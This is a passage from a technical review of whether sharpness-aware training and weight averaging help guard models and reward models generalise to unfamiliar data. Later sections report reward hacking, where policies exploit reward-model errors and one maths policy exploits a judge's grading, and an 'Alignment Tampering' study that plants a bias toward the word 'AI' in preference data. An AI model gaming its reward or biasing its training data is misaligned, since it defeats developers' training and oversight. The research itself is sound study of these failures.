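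| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.57 |

The flattest networks performed about as badly as any in the table, while those trained with SAM were sharper and performed better. Raising SAM's radius from 0.05 to 0.25 increased accuracy to 83.5 per cent and the Fisher-Rao norm to 8.7. At 0.5 the networks were sharper still, but accuracy fell to 62.9 per cent.

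Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. In one experiment, small networks were trained to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. As the rings moved closer together, the trained networks became sharper, although they all classified every test point correctly. A tight boundary needs precise weights, whether or not the network has memorised anything.

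Differences in confidence may explain some of the results in the table, as they may in Harwani's addition experiments. The ordinary networks classified all their training images correctly, while those trained with augmentation and SAM got about 98 per cent right, so the flattest networks may have been the most confident.

The pattern also has exceptions. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM made ResNet-18 slightly flatter and raised its accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent. Augmentation made another network, VGG19, much sharper and lowered its accuracy from 60.4 to 57.8 per cent. In a small text experiment where a language model guessed which country a name came from, SAM increased the Fisher-Rao norm tenfold but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.4 per cent compared with 87.6.

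*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* found the opposite effect on CIFAR, where three augmentation methods that keep some altered images close to the originals gave flatter minima than ordinary training. That study used different augmentations and measures of sharpness.

### Flatness and confidence

A monitor's confidence matters as well as its accuracy, especially if it passes uncertain cases to a larger model. Expected calibration error measures the gap between the two. It groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. If a classifier is 95 per cent confident about 100 prompts and gets 80 right, the error for that group is 0.15.

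*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked calibration error and curvature while a small network trained on CIFAR-10. On the training images, the two rose and fell together, with average Pearson correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 for five optimisers. On test images, the correlation was 0.96 or higher for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and SAM, but only 0.15 for AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, and −0.10 for Muon.

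The explanation depends on the margin m, the output for the correct class minus the highest other output. Let Q be the average of e^(−m). Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its calibration error on those examples lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where K is the number of classes. Q also limits the curvature if small weight changes have a bounded effect on the outputs. With two classes and a margin of 3 on every example, Q is 0.05 and the calibration error is between 0.025 and 0.05. Larger margins reduce both the error and the limit on curvature.

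On new data, some margins are negative. A mistake with a margin of −3 contributes about 20 to Q instead of 0.05, and further training can make the network more confident in that mistake while its training loss gets flatter. Morosini and colleagues also found that SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary training did, but calibration error peaked at about the same level with both. They didn't test language models or shifted data.

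### What correlation cannot show

These correlations don't rule out a benefit from flatness when nothing else changes. Suppose lower sharpness alone reduces a guard model's error in a new language by 2 percentage points, but the high learning rate that produced the flatter model adds 5 points by damaging pretrained features. The flatter model then has 3 points more error, even though flatness helped. A positive correlation can also mislead if some other setting makes models both flatter and better.

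Changing flatness alone is difficult because any method that changes it also changes other things about training. Mason-Williams and colleagues used matched seeds but still leave open whether flatness itself causes better performance on new data. Trials that switch SAM on and keep everything else the same can still show whether SAM helps, even if flatness isn't the reason.

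## Does sharpness-aware training raise accuracy on unseen domains?

For image classifiers, SAM helps a little on average. On the standard benchmark, it beats ordinary training by 0.3 or 1.2 percentage points, depending on which baseline run we use. It does clearly worse than ordinary training on one of the five datasets. Weight averaging raises accuracy more, but probably not because it finds flatter minima. The best results for sharpness-aware training come from newer versions that account for each training domain separately.

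### The DomainBed benchmark

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty training methods for unseen domains, but they had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. Cha and colleagues and most later researchers use these five:

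| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife photographs from four camera locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, including clip art, paintings and quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

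The researcher leaves out one domain, trains a network on the others and measures its accuracy on the one left out. The researcher repeats this for each domain and averages the accuracies to get the dataset's score. The equivalent for a guard model would be to train on several safety datasets and test on another.

Choosing settings such as the learning rate is difficult because the developer has no validation data from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing them. The first uses validation images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the domain left out. The third uses images from the hidden domain itself. They don't accept the third as a valid benchmark because it gives away information about the test. They tried 20 random settings for each method and hidden domain, then repeated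 the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training performed about as well as eight methods designed for unseen domains. It also beat the best published results on several datasets, with 85.7 per cent on PACS against 84.5, and 67.5 on OfficeHome against 65.5. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from comparing new methods with weak baselines. They used standard data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier researchers, and these changes helped ordinary training as much as they helped the specialised methods.

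### SWAD and SAM

Cha and colleagues were the first to test a flatness-seeking method on this benchmark. Their method, SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), is a variant of SWA that averages the weights after every training step, whereas SWA saves them every few epochs and usually averages fewer than ten copies. SWAD also uses the validation loss to decide when to start and stop averaging, so that it leaves out weights from late in training, when the network has begun to overfit.

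Averaging starts at the first measurement of validation loss that is followed by two that are no lower. It stops after six measurements in a row are above that starting loss multiplied by a set factor, 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets. For example, if the starting loss is 0.40 and the factor is 1.3, averaging stops after six measurements in a row above 0.52.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the hidden domains. The first row is the published result for ordinary training, and the second is from Cha and colleagues' own runs.

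| Training method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (published) | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary (rerun) | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM and SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

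Cha and colleagues report a gain of 1.2 points for SAM over the published average of 63.3 for ordinary training. But they trained on DomainNet for 15,000 steps instead of the usual 5,000, and the longer training alone raised accuracy there with ordinary training from 40.9 to 44.0. Compared with their own rerun of ordinary training, SAM gains only 0.3 points on average, while SWAD still gains 2.7.

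SAM's average gain is small, but its effect varies widely between datasets. Compared with the rerun, SAM scores about two points higher on each of PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome but 4.5 points lower on TerraIncognita. Even the lower published score for ordinary training on TerraIncognita is 2.8 points above SAM's.

In a separate experiment on PACS, Cha and colleagues divided the images differently so that they could also test on new images from the training domains. SAM raised accuracy on these images from 96.6 to 97.4 per cent, a statistically significant gain. On the unseen domains, accuracy rose from 85.3 to 85.5 per cent, which was not significant. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, raised accuracy by one percentage point on the training domains but lowered it by 1.5 points on the unseen ones.

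SAM's result on PACS goes against the conjecture by Cha and colleagues that flatness helps more on unseen domains.

### Why averaging beats SAM

Flatness alone does not seem to explain SWAD's success, because SAM can find minima at least as flat as weight averaging does and still be less accurate on an unseen domain. Ramé and colleagues trained networks on three OfficeHome domains, tested them on the fourth, "Art", and measured flatness by the total curvature of the loss. SAM's solutions were at least as flat as those from a moving average of the weights, on both the training domains and Art. But SAM reached 63.5 per cent accuracy on Art, compared with 65.0 for the moving average and 62.9 for ordinary training.

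Combining SAM with the moving average gave flatter solutions than either method alone, but they were less accurate than the moving average alone. SAM also lowered the accuracy of diverse weight averaging (DiWA), which Ramé and colleagues propose. DiWA takes the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from each of several training runs that start from the same pretrained network, and averages their weights. It reached 67.3 per cent on "Art" with 20 ordinary runs and 66.7 with 20 SAM runs. The table from Cha and colleagues has a similar drop, from 66.9 for SWAD alone to 65.5 with SAM. They suggest that SAM makes the averaged weights too similar to one another.

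Ramé and colleagues compared flatness on only one hidden domain, but their results on all five datasets also count against the flatness explanation. A single ordinary network reached 64.6 per cent accuracy. Averaging the weights of 20 networks gave 66.8 per cent, and averaging the predictions of 20 networks instead gave 67.1. The 20 networks came from ordinary training, with no step that made them flatter, so most of the gain seems to come from combining models that make different mistakes.

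This would also explain why SWAD helped more on shifted images in a further test by Cha and colleagues. SWAD raised accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet's own test images and by 2.1 points on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. Networks disagree more on unfamiliar images, so averaging removes more disagreement there.

Averaging networks doesn't help when they all learn the same wrong cue. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time. Averaging would have the same problem with a guard model that relies on violent wording, since twenty copies trained on the same prompts would probably all rely on that wording.

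### Eight versions of SAM on four small datasets

Schapiro and Zhao report a much larger benefit, with SAM beating Adam by 4.76 per cent on average. They trained small networks on one domain and tested them on another, using four datasets. In the first, the test digits are rotated by 60 degrees. In the second, the training pixels range from 0 to 1, and every test pixel is raised by 1. The task in the third is to predict forest type from land measurements, with training sites near water and test sites far from it. The task in the fourth is to predict gender from American school portraits, with the oldest pictures for training and the newest for testing.

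These are the accuracies in per cent for Adam, SAM and four of the seven other versions they tried:

| Optimiser | Rotated digits | Brightened digits | Forest type | Portraits | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.3 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 86.4 | – |
| SAM | 26.1 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 87.8 | 3.4 |
| NoSAM | 24.8 | 95.3 | 72.5 | 87.7 | 3.5 |
| LookSAM | 25.8 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 88.1 | 4.2 |
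| FisherSAM | 27.2 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 88.7 | 4.8 |
| FriendlySAM | 26.8 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 90.8 | 5.1 |

The 4.76 per cent is a relative gain, so a rise from 85.0 to 93.9 counts as 10.5 per cent. SAM's average gain is 3.4 percentage points, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the brightened digits.

That dataset suits the theory unusually well because adding 1 to every pixel has the same effect on this kind of network as changing the constants in its first layer, except perhaps at the edges of the image. Rotating the images has no such equivalent in the weights, and SAM gained 0.8 points there, well within the variation between runs.

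Schapiro and Zhao report a learning rate of 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for Adam. Learning rates affect both flatness and accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from SAM's perturbation. SAM also used about twice as much computation, because both methods trained for the same number of epochs.

Schapiro and Zhao also report that the strongest versions beat Adam by 8.01 per cent, but they picked the best version for each dataset after seeing the test results. A developer would have to choose one version in advance, and the best single choice, FriendlySAM, gains 5.1 points. FriendlySAM removes the part of the uphill direction that the whole training set shares and keeps the part specific to the current batch.

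NoSAM perturbs only the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and hold a small share of its weights. It did about as well as full SAM, so SAM's benefit may not come from low sharpness across the whole network.

### Why SAM can treat domains unequally

SAM fails most clearly on TerraIncognita. In *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tried a range of perturbation radii on this dataset, and SAM did worse than ordinary training at every one. It was less accurate even on new photographs from the training locations, at 88.9 per cent against 93.6 per cent for ordinary training.

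They attribute this to SAM's uphill step, which moves the weights in the direction of the average gradient across all the training domains. A domain that the network has not yet learned well tends to have a large gradient, so it largely determines the direction of that step.

Suppose two equally large domains have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5), so SAM's uphill step with ρ = 0.1 is about (0.095, 0.032). This step raises the first domain's loss by about 0.285 and the second's by about 0.032. SAM hardly measures the sharpness of the second domain's loss, so it does little to flatten it.

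Domain-inspired SAM (DISAM) changes how much each domain contributes to the uphill direction. The weight for domain i is

α_i − (2λ/M)(L_i − L̄)

where α_i is the domain's share of the training examples, L_i is its loss, L̄ is the average loss over the M domains, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Domains with above-average loss count for less. If the losses in the example are 1.0 and 0.2 and λ has its default value of 0.1, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.46 and 0.54. The first domain's loss then rises 7.7 times as much as the second's, instead of 9 times. The downhill step still treats all the examples as usual.

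With this change, average accuracy on the five datasets rose from SAM's 64.5 per cent to 66.4. On TerraIncognita it rose from 43.3 to 47.9, above the published 46.1 for ordinary training. DISAM requires the domain of each training example. A developer who combines several safety datasets has that information, but one who trains on unlabelled traffic from many sources may not.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. This is closer to how developers make guard models. In their runs, CLIPOOD, a fine-tuning method designed for unseen domains, averaged 77.9 per cent. Adding SAM lowered this to 76.9, mainly because accuracy on DomainNet fell from 63.1 to 58.6. DISAM raised the average to 78.8, but CLIPOOD's developers had reported 78.6 without DISAM. SAM raised the average from 73.4 to 74.2 when used with CoOp, a method that trains only a short prompt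 and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged.

In another test, the researchers removed half of the classes from the training data and measured accuracy on those classes in an unseen domain. CLIP scored 67.4 per cent without fine-tuning and 66.9 after fine-tuning with CLIPOOD. Adding SAM to CLIPOOD left accuracy at 66.9, while adding DISAM raised it to 69.7. Guard models have a similar problem when a new category of harm appears.

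### Flat on average but sharp in each domain

The average loss can be flat even when the loss in each domain is sharp. Suppose the loss is 10|w − 0.1| in one domain and 10|w + 0.1| in another. The average is 1 for any w between −0.1 and 0.1, but moving w from 0 to 0.05 lowers the first loss from 1 to 0.5 and raises the second from 1 to 1.5. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) call such solutions "fake flat minima" in *DGSAM*, and found that SAM reached them on PACS.

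Their method, DGSAM, takes uphill steps one training domain at a time, in random order, and computes each step from that domain's gradient alone. It then reuses these gradients for the downhill step. With three training domains, it computes four single-domain gradients per update, compared with six for SAM and three for ordinary training.

DGSAM has the highest average of any single optimiser in their comparison:

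| Training method | TerraIncognita | Average over five datasets | Spread between hidden domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.0 | 63.8 | 11.4 |
| SAM | 43.3 | 64.5 | 11.2 |
| DISAM | 46.6 | 65.9 | 10.9 |
| SWAD | 50.0 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| DGSAM | 49.9 | 67.2 | 10.3 |
| DGSAM and SWAD | 51.1 | 67.8 | 10.4 |

The last column shows the standard deviation of accuracy across a dataset's hidden domains, averaged over the five datasets. This spread matters for a guard model because the model can have high average accuracy and still handle one language or type of attack badly. SAM barely changes the spread, while DGSAM reduces it by about one point.

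DGSAM's lead over SWAD is only 0.3 points, and Song and colleagues took the results for the other methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. The five SAM scores match those that Cha and colleagues published in 2021, and they also appear in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The figure of 64.5 in all three papers therefore looks like a single measurement.

Song and colleagues also measured sharpness on DomainNet. SAM's solution had an average sharpness of 4.8 in the five training domains and 71 in the hidden domain. For DGSAM, the figures were 3.0 and 42. DGSAM's solution was therefore less sharp than SAM's in both the training and hidden domains, but both solutions were still about 14 times as sharp in the hidden domain as in the training domains. A developer can't assume that a loss that is flat on the training domains is also flat elsewhere.

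### How much comes from pretraining

Nearly all the networks in these DomainBed comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this leaks some information about the test, since many of the "unseen" domains also consist of photographs.

They compared training only the final layer of the pretrained network, as in a linear probe, with training all the weights. If the network were learning mainly from the training domains, training all the weights should work better. On OfficeHome it did worse, reaching 65.5 per cent accuracy against 67.9 for the final layer alone. On the sketches in PACS, which look nothing like ImageNet images, it reached 77.1 per cent against 45.9.

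The researchers then switched to MoCo-v2, a form of pretraining that uses images without labels. Training the whole model now gave higher accuracy on OfficeHome too, at 57.3 per cent against 43.4. The ranking of ten methods for unseen domains also changed when the researchers reran them with this pretraining.

A method can therefore score well on DomainBed by preserving what the network learned from ImageNet, without learning anything more general from the training domains. Preserving pretrained knowledge would still help a guard model when new prompts resemble its pretraining text, but it would help less against forms of attack invented after pretraining.

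Yu and colleagues also measured the gain from using the test domain to choose settings, which was between 0.07 and 1.26 points in four experiments. SAM's average gain on DomainBed is within this range, so a small amount of tuning on the test domains could produce a difference of the same size.

### Compressed models

Quantisation tests flatness more directly because it changes the weights themselves. It stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs faster. With values spaced 0.1 apart, for example, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Such changes should harm a model less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

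Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, trained quantised image networks with and without a flatness term taken from SAGM, a version of SAM that trains on the ordinary loss and the perturbed loss together. On DomainNet, the term raised accuracy on unseen domains at every precision they tried. With eight-bit weights, accuracy rose from 39.1 to 41.1 per cent, about the same as the unquantised network's 41.0 per cent. On PACS with three-bit weights, the term lowered accuracy from 54.4 to 50.6 per cent.

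The researchers traced the problem to the scale factors, which set the spacing between the allowed values. In some layers, the ordinary gradient and the flatness gradient pushed the scale factor in opposite directions and cancelled out. Their method, FQAT, ignores the ordinary gradient for the scale factors there. It reached 55.8 per cent accuracy on PACS at three bits. The paper's headline gain of 5.24 points is over the version that SAGM had made worse. The gain over quantised training with no flatness term is 1.5 points, and results varied by about that much across the two random seeds.

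Pretraining mattered far more than flatness here as well. Jiang and colleagues used MoCo-v2 pretraining to avoid the leak that Yu and colleagues describe. In one four-bit test with the art paintings in PACS as the unseen domain, switching to ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy from 51 to 77 per cent.

### From images to text

SAM and weight averaging may rank differently for language models. In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training, SAM, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), and the two methods combined on a wide range of tasks. SAM gave the best result in 7 of 10 experiments on text, while SWA often failed to improve transformers and sometimes made them worse. On graph-structured data, SWA beat ordinary training in 10 of 12 experiments, and SAM did so in only 4.

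Across one set of experiments on standard tasks, the effect of flatness methods ranged from a loss of 0.3 per cent to a gain of 2.6 per cent. Those experiments don't measure how much of the gain remains on a new domain, and on PACS most of SAM's gain disappeared when the domain changed. SWAD's lead on DomainBed is also weak evidence about guard models, because it comes from convolutional networks that classify images. A developer who wants to use either method on a text classifier would have to test both on a domain left out of training.

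## Does it make reward models more reliable outside their training data?

No published study appears to have trained a language reward model with SAM and measured its accuracy on unfamiliar preference data. The closest experiments average the weights of several reward models, flatten something other than the reward model's training loss, or apply SAM to other kinds of learned evaluators. Some report large gains, but none shows that a flatter reward model ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately.

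### How much accuracy reward models lose

An early measurement comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested one reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, on pairs of summaries. It was right when it gave the better summary the higher score. They then translated the original texts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German:

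| Original text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would get 50 per cent right, so translating both the prompts and the responses removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Unfamiliar responses lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did.

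LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the summaries at random. When they corrupted a small share of the words, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, which left it overconfident. With heavy corruption, its confidence fell as well, and it was better calibrated than on clean summaries. A reward model's confidence may therefore be a less reliable guide to its errors on slightly unusual responses than on obvious nonsense.

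Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. The model seems to have scored summaries partly on qualities such as fluency, which don't depend on the source text.

### Why a searching policy is a harder test

A fixed test set shows how often a reward model is wrong on typical responses. Rare errors matter much more during training, because training favours overrated responses. A reward model that badly overrates one response in a hundred could still look excellent on a fixed test. But if a developer samples 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is badly overrated, and it will probably be the one kept. With 405 samples, the chance is 98 per cent.

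Reinforcement learning also changes which responses the policy writes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on summaries of Reddit posts, using a stronger model as the "gold" judge. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries fell towards 50 per cent, the level of random guessing. By comparison, LeVine and colleagues' model was 64 per cent accurate on text translated into another language.

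A small accuracy gain on a fixed set of unfamiliar responses is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will remain reliable when a policy is trained against it. The gain may come from typical responses, and the reward model may still make the errors that the policy will learn to exploit.

### What SAM would do to a reward model

The final layer of a reward model usually computes a score w · h, where h is the list of features from the layers below. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between two scores, w · (h⁺ − h⁻), so it is the logistic loss of a linear probe whose input is the difference in features. If only the final layer is trained and each pair has its own perturbation, SAM subtracts ρ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ from every score difference.

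If the difference between the features has length 4 and ρ is 0.05, a score difference of 1.5 falls to 1.3, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.24. As with the probe, training can offset this reduction by making w longer, without changing any ranking. A lasting benefit on unfamiliar responses would probably have to come from changes in the deeper layers, which this calculation doesn't cover.

SAM might help because reward models are trained on noisy labels. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, note that the human labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed on only 72.6 per cent of comparisons. SAM has helped image classifiers trained on randomly wrong labels. But Ramé and colleagues also note that labellers often rely on simple signs of quality such as length, bullet points and politeness. These errors follow a pattern, so a model can learn them as if they were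 real preferences.

Some evidence also suggests that sensitivity to weight changes reveals a reward model's mistakes. In the training method that Ono and colleagues use, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage, A, is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the reward model gets the sign of A wrong, training can reinforce a response that it should discourage.

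Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the final layer's weights that would flip this sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the average of the group's features. For an advantage of 0.5, Δ is 0.25 if the response's features are 2 away from the average, and 0.05 if they are 10 away. Responses with a larger Δ more often had the same sign under the gold judge. Part of this pattern may reflect the size of the advantage itself, since Δ grows with it.

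SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the weight change it guards against. With ε = 0.1, the first response keeps 60 per cent of its influence, while the second gets a factor of −1, which reverses its effect on training. The method kept the reward model's accuracy on the policy's summaries at around 60 per cent.

The share of summaries that the gold judge preferred to human-written ones rose from 21 to 60 per cent with the smallest policy, which has a billion weights. With a 1.5-billion-weight policy from another model family, it was 67 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 66 with SignCert-PO. The researchers chose every method's settings using the same gold score they report. SignCert-PO leaves the reward model unchanged, so these results show how to use a fragile reward model more cautiously, but not whether SAM would train a better one.

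### Averaging the weights of several reward models

WARM (weight averaged reward models) is the best-known attempt to apply methods for unseen domains to reward models. It adapts diverse weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues developed for image classifiers. WARM trains several reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same preference data, then averages their weights. The training runs differ in the order of the examples, the learning rate and other settings, and some start from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

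Ramé and colleagues trained reward models on summaries written by versions of GPT-3 and tested them on 92,000 pairs written by a different family of models, PaLM. Individual reward models scored about 76 per cent, and averaging two of them added less than one percentage point.

The effect on policies was much larger. A policy trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model, as judged by the same large language model that had labelled the training data. Policies trained with WARM also scored higher on a separate, larger reward model, and their scores took longer to collapse. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak score. Ramé and colleagues averaged the models that were most accurate on the PaLM summaries, so that test set was not entirely unseen.

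Accuracy on a fixed set can also understate a benefit, as it did here, where accuracy rose by less than a point but the win rate was 79 per cent. A slightly more accurate reward model may avoid the particular errors that a policy would have exploited.

Flatness may not explain any of this benefit. Averaging the scores of two reward models gave almost the same accuracy on the PaLM summaries as averaging their weights, even though averaging scores doesn't move either model to a flatter minimum. Ramé and colleagues attribute the shared benefit to lower variance, an explanation that also fits weight averaging in image classifiers.

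Weight averaging did have an advantage over score averaging when a policy was trained against the combined reward model. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of very many runs gives the feature an influence proportional to p. Averaging the weights makes it proportional to p², because the feature must be present both in the layers that detect it and in the final layer that uses it. A quirk that one run in five learns would keep a fifth of its influence under score averaging and a twenty-fifth under weight averaging. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did, as the explanation predicts.

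### A bias that every run learns

If every run learns the same bias, p is 1 and averaging removes none of it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of reward models that all favour long summaries.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a severe case. They trained a language model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good responses that mention "AI" or poor ones that don't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the best and worst for each prompt as a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12 per cent.

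A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the word "AI". When Hahm and colleagues gave it 1,000 pairs with similar content, it scored the version that mentioned "AI" higher in 77 per cent of them. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of responses containing the word from 19 to 100 per cent.

WARM didn't prevent this. Its bias rate also reached 100 per cent, and rose much faster than those of the two other robust reward models tested, InfoRM and RRM, which peaked at 59 and 67 per cent. But the policy trained with WARM also improved the most, winning over 90 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, against 64 per cent for InfoRM and 70 per cent for RRM. InfoRM and RRM limited quality as well as bias because the two were linked in the training data.

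Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and they don't know whether it arises in ordinary training. The reward model also isn't the only cause of the bias. The bias still grew when they picked the best of several responses using independent reward models that had no preference for the word "AI", because the responses that mentioned it were better.

They didn't test SAM, but there is little reason to expect it to do better. In the constructed example with two probes, the probe that relied on violent wording was also the flatter of the two.

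### Flattening an image reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) applies the idea of flatness to the score that a reward model gives an image. It studies image generators that learn by following the reward model's gradient. A generator can exploit the reward model by adding details that people hardly notice but that raise the score a great deal, much as an attacker fools an image classifier.

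Before each update, Kim and Sim's method changes the generated image slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest, then uses the gradient at the changed image. Suppose one image scores 5 but drops to 2 after a small change, while another drops only from 4 to 3.8. Ordinary training favours the first image, but this method favours the second. Kim and Sim also perturb the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the score, as SAM would, but they never retrain the reward model.

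To check for exploitation, they scored the images with two other reward models not used in training, PickScore and ImageReward. When they trained the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a method called AlignProp, adding the perturbations raised the score used for training from 24.9 to 32.0, PickScore from 20.2 to 21.5, and ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53. Without the perturbations, AlignProp lowered PickScore from the original generator's 20.6 to 20.2.

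The gains were smaller with stronger training methods. For DRTune, one of these methods, PickScore rose from 21.91 to 21.92. ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 0.90 in the text and the ablation results, but the main results table gives 1.45. Using either perturbation alone slightly lowered DRTune's PickScore.

Kim and Sim also tracked one training run and found that the other two scores, PickScore and ImageReward, were lower when the reward was sharper around the generated images (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). This could be because sharpness and exploitation both grew as training went on. Seventeen people also compared images in a human study, but Kim and Sim consider it too small for definite conclusions.

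This is evidence for smoothing a reward model's response to its input, which differs from the flatness that SAM would give it. The method also depends on small, continuous changes to pixels, and text has no exact equivalent.

### Flattening the policy

Another way to keep a reward model accurate is to steer the policy away from responses the reward model misjudges. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) do this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by penalising the squared length of the policy's gradient. They estimate the penalty's effect from a second gradient at slightly shifted weights, so each update resembles a SAM step.

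They argue that if two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, because true quality shouldn't change so abruptly. A policy at a flat maximum should produce fewer such pairs. The proof assumes actions that vary continuously with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't directly cover text.

The experiments are consistent with the argument. While a one-billion-weight model learned to summarise, its gradient, its sharpness and the reward model's loss on its summaries fell together within each stage of training. In a test on general instructions, a three-billion-weight model trained with the penalty had a win rate of 59.2 per cent against reference responses. The win rate was 52.8 per cent with the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, and 44.2 per cent with neither. At 1.5 billion weights, the lead over the KL penalty was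 only 1.6 percentage points.

The gradient penalty also helped when a language model judged answers to school maths problems. Without any penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit errors in the judge's grading, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. Accuracy reached 55.5 per cent with the KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with the gradient penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward model might also have flat regions where its scores are wrong. The penalty could then lead the policy into them, and the small gradient there would be misleading. They saw no such case. It seems plausible for a reward model that consistently overrates long answers, since small changes to a long answer barely affect its length.

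### SAM on other learned evaluators

Two studies use SAM itself to train an evaluator, though neither uses preference data. *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima* (Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues, 2025) applies it to world models, which predict the outcome of each possible action. An agent uses these predictions to choose its actions, so it can exploit a world model's errors much as a policy exploits a reward model's.

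The researchers used SAM only for the world model and left the planner and the policy unchanged. The world models became flatter and predicted the value of actions more accurately, and the agents earned higher rewards in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. This is the closest evidence here to the missing experiment, because it changes the evaluator's optimiser and then measures how well an agent performs using that evaluator. The main difference is in the data. A world model learns from actual outcomes, and its agent usually keeps collecting new ones, which can expose the model's errors. A reward model learns from people's opinions, and developers often leave it fixed while the policy changes.

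The second study concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions. The agent learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward of an action. The training target is the immediate reward plus the function's own estimate for the next step, multiplied by a discount. With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and a next estimate of 10, the target is 10. If the next estimate should have been 8, the target is 1.8 too high, and SAM measures sharpness around the wrong value.

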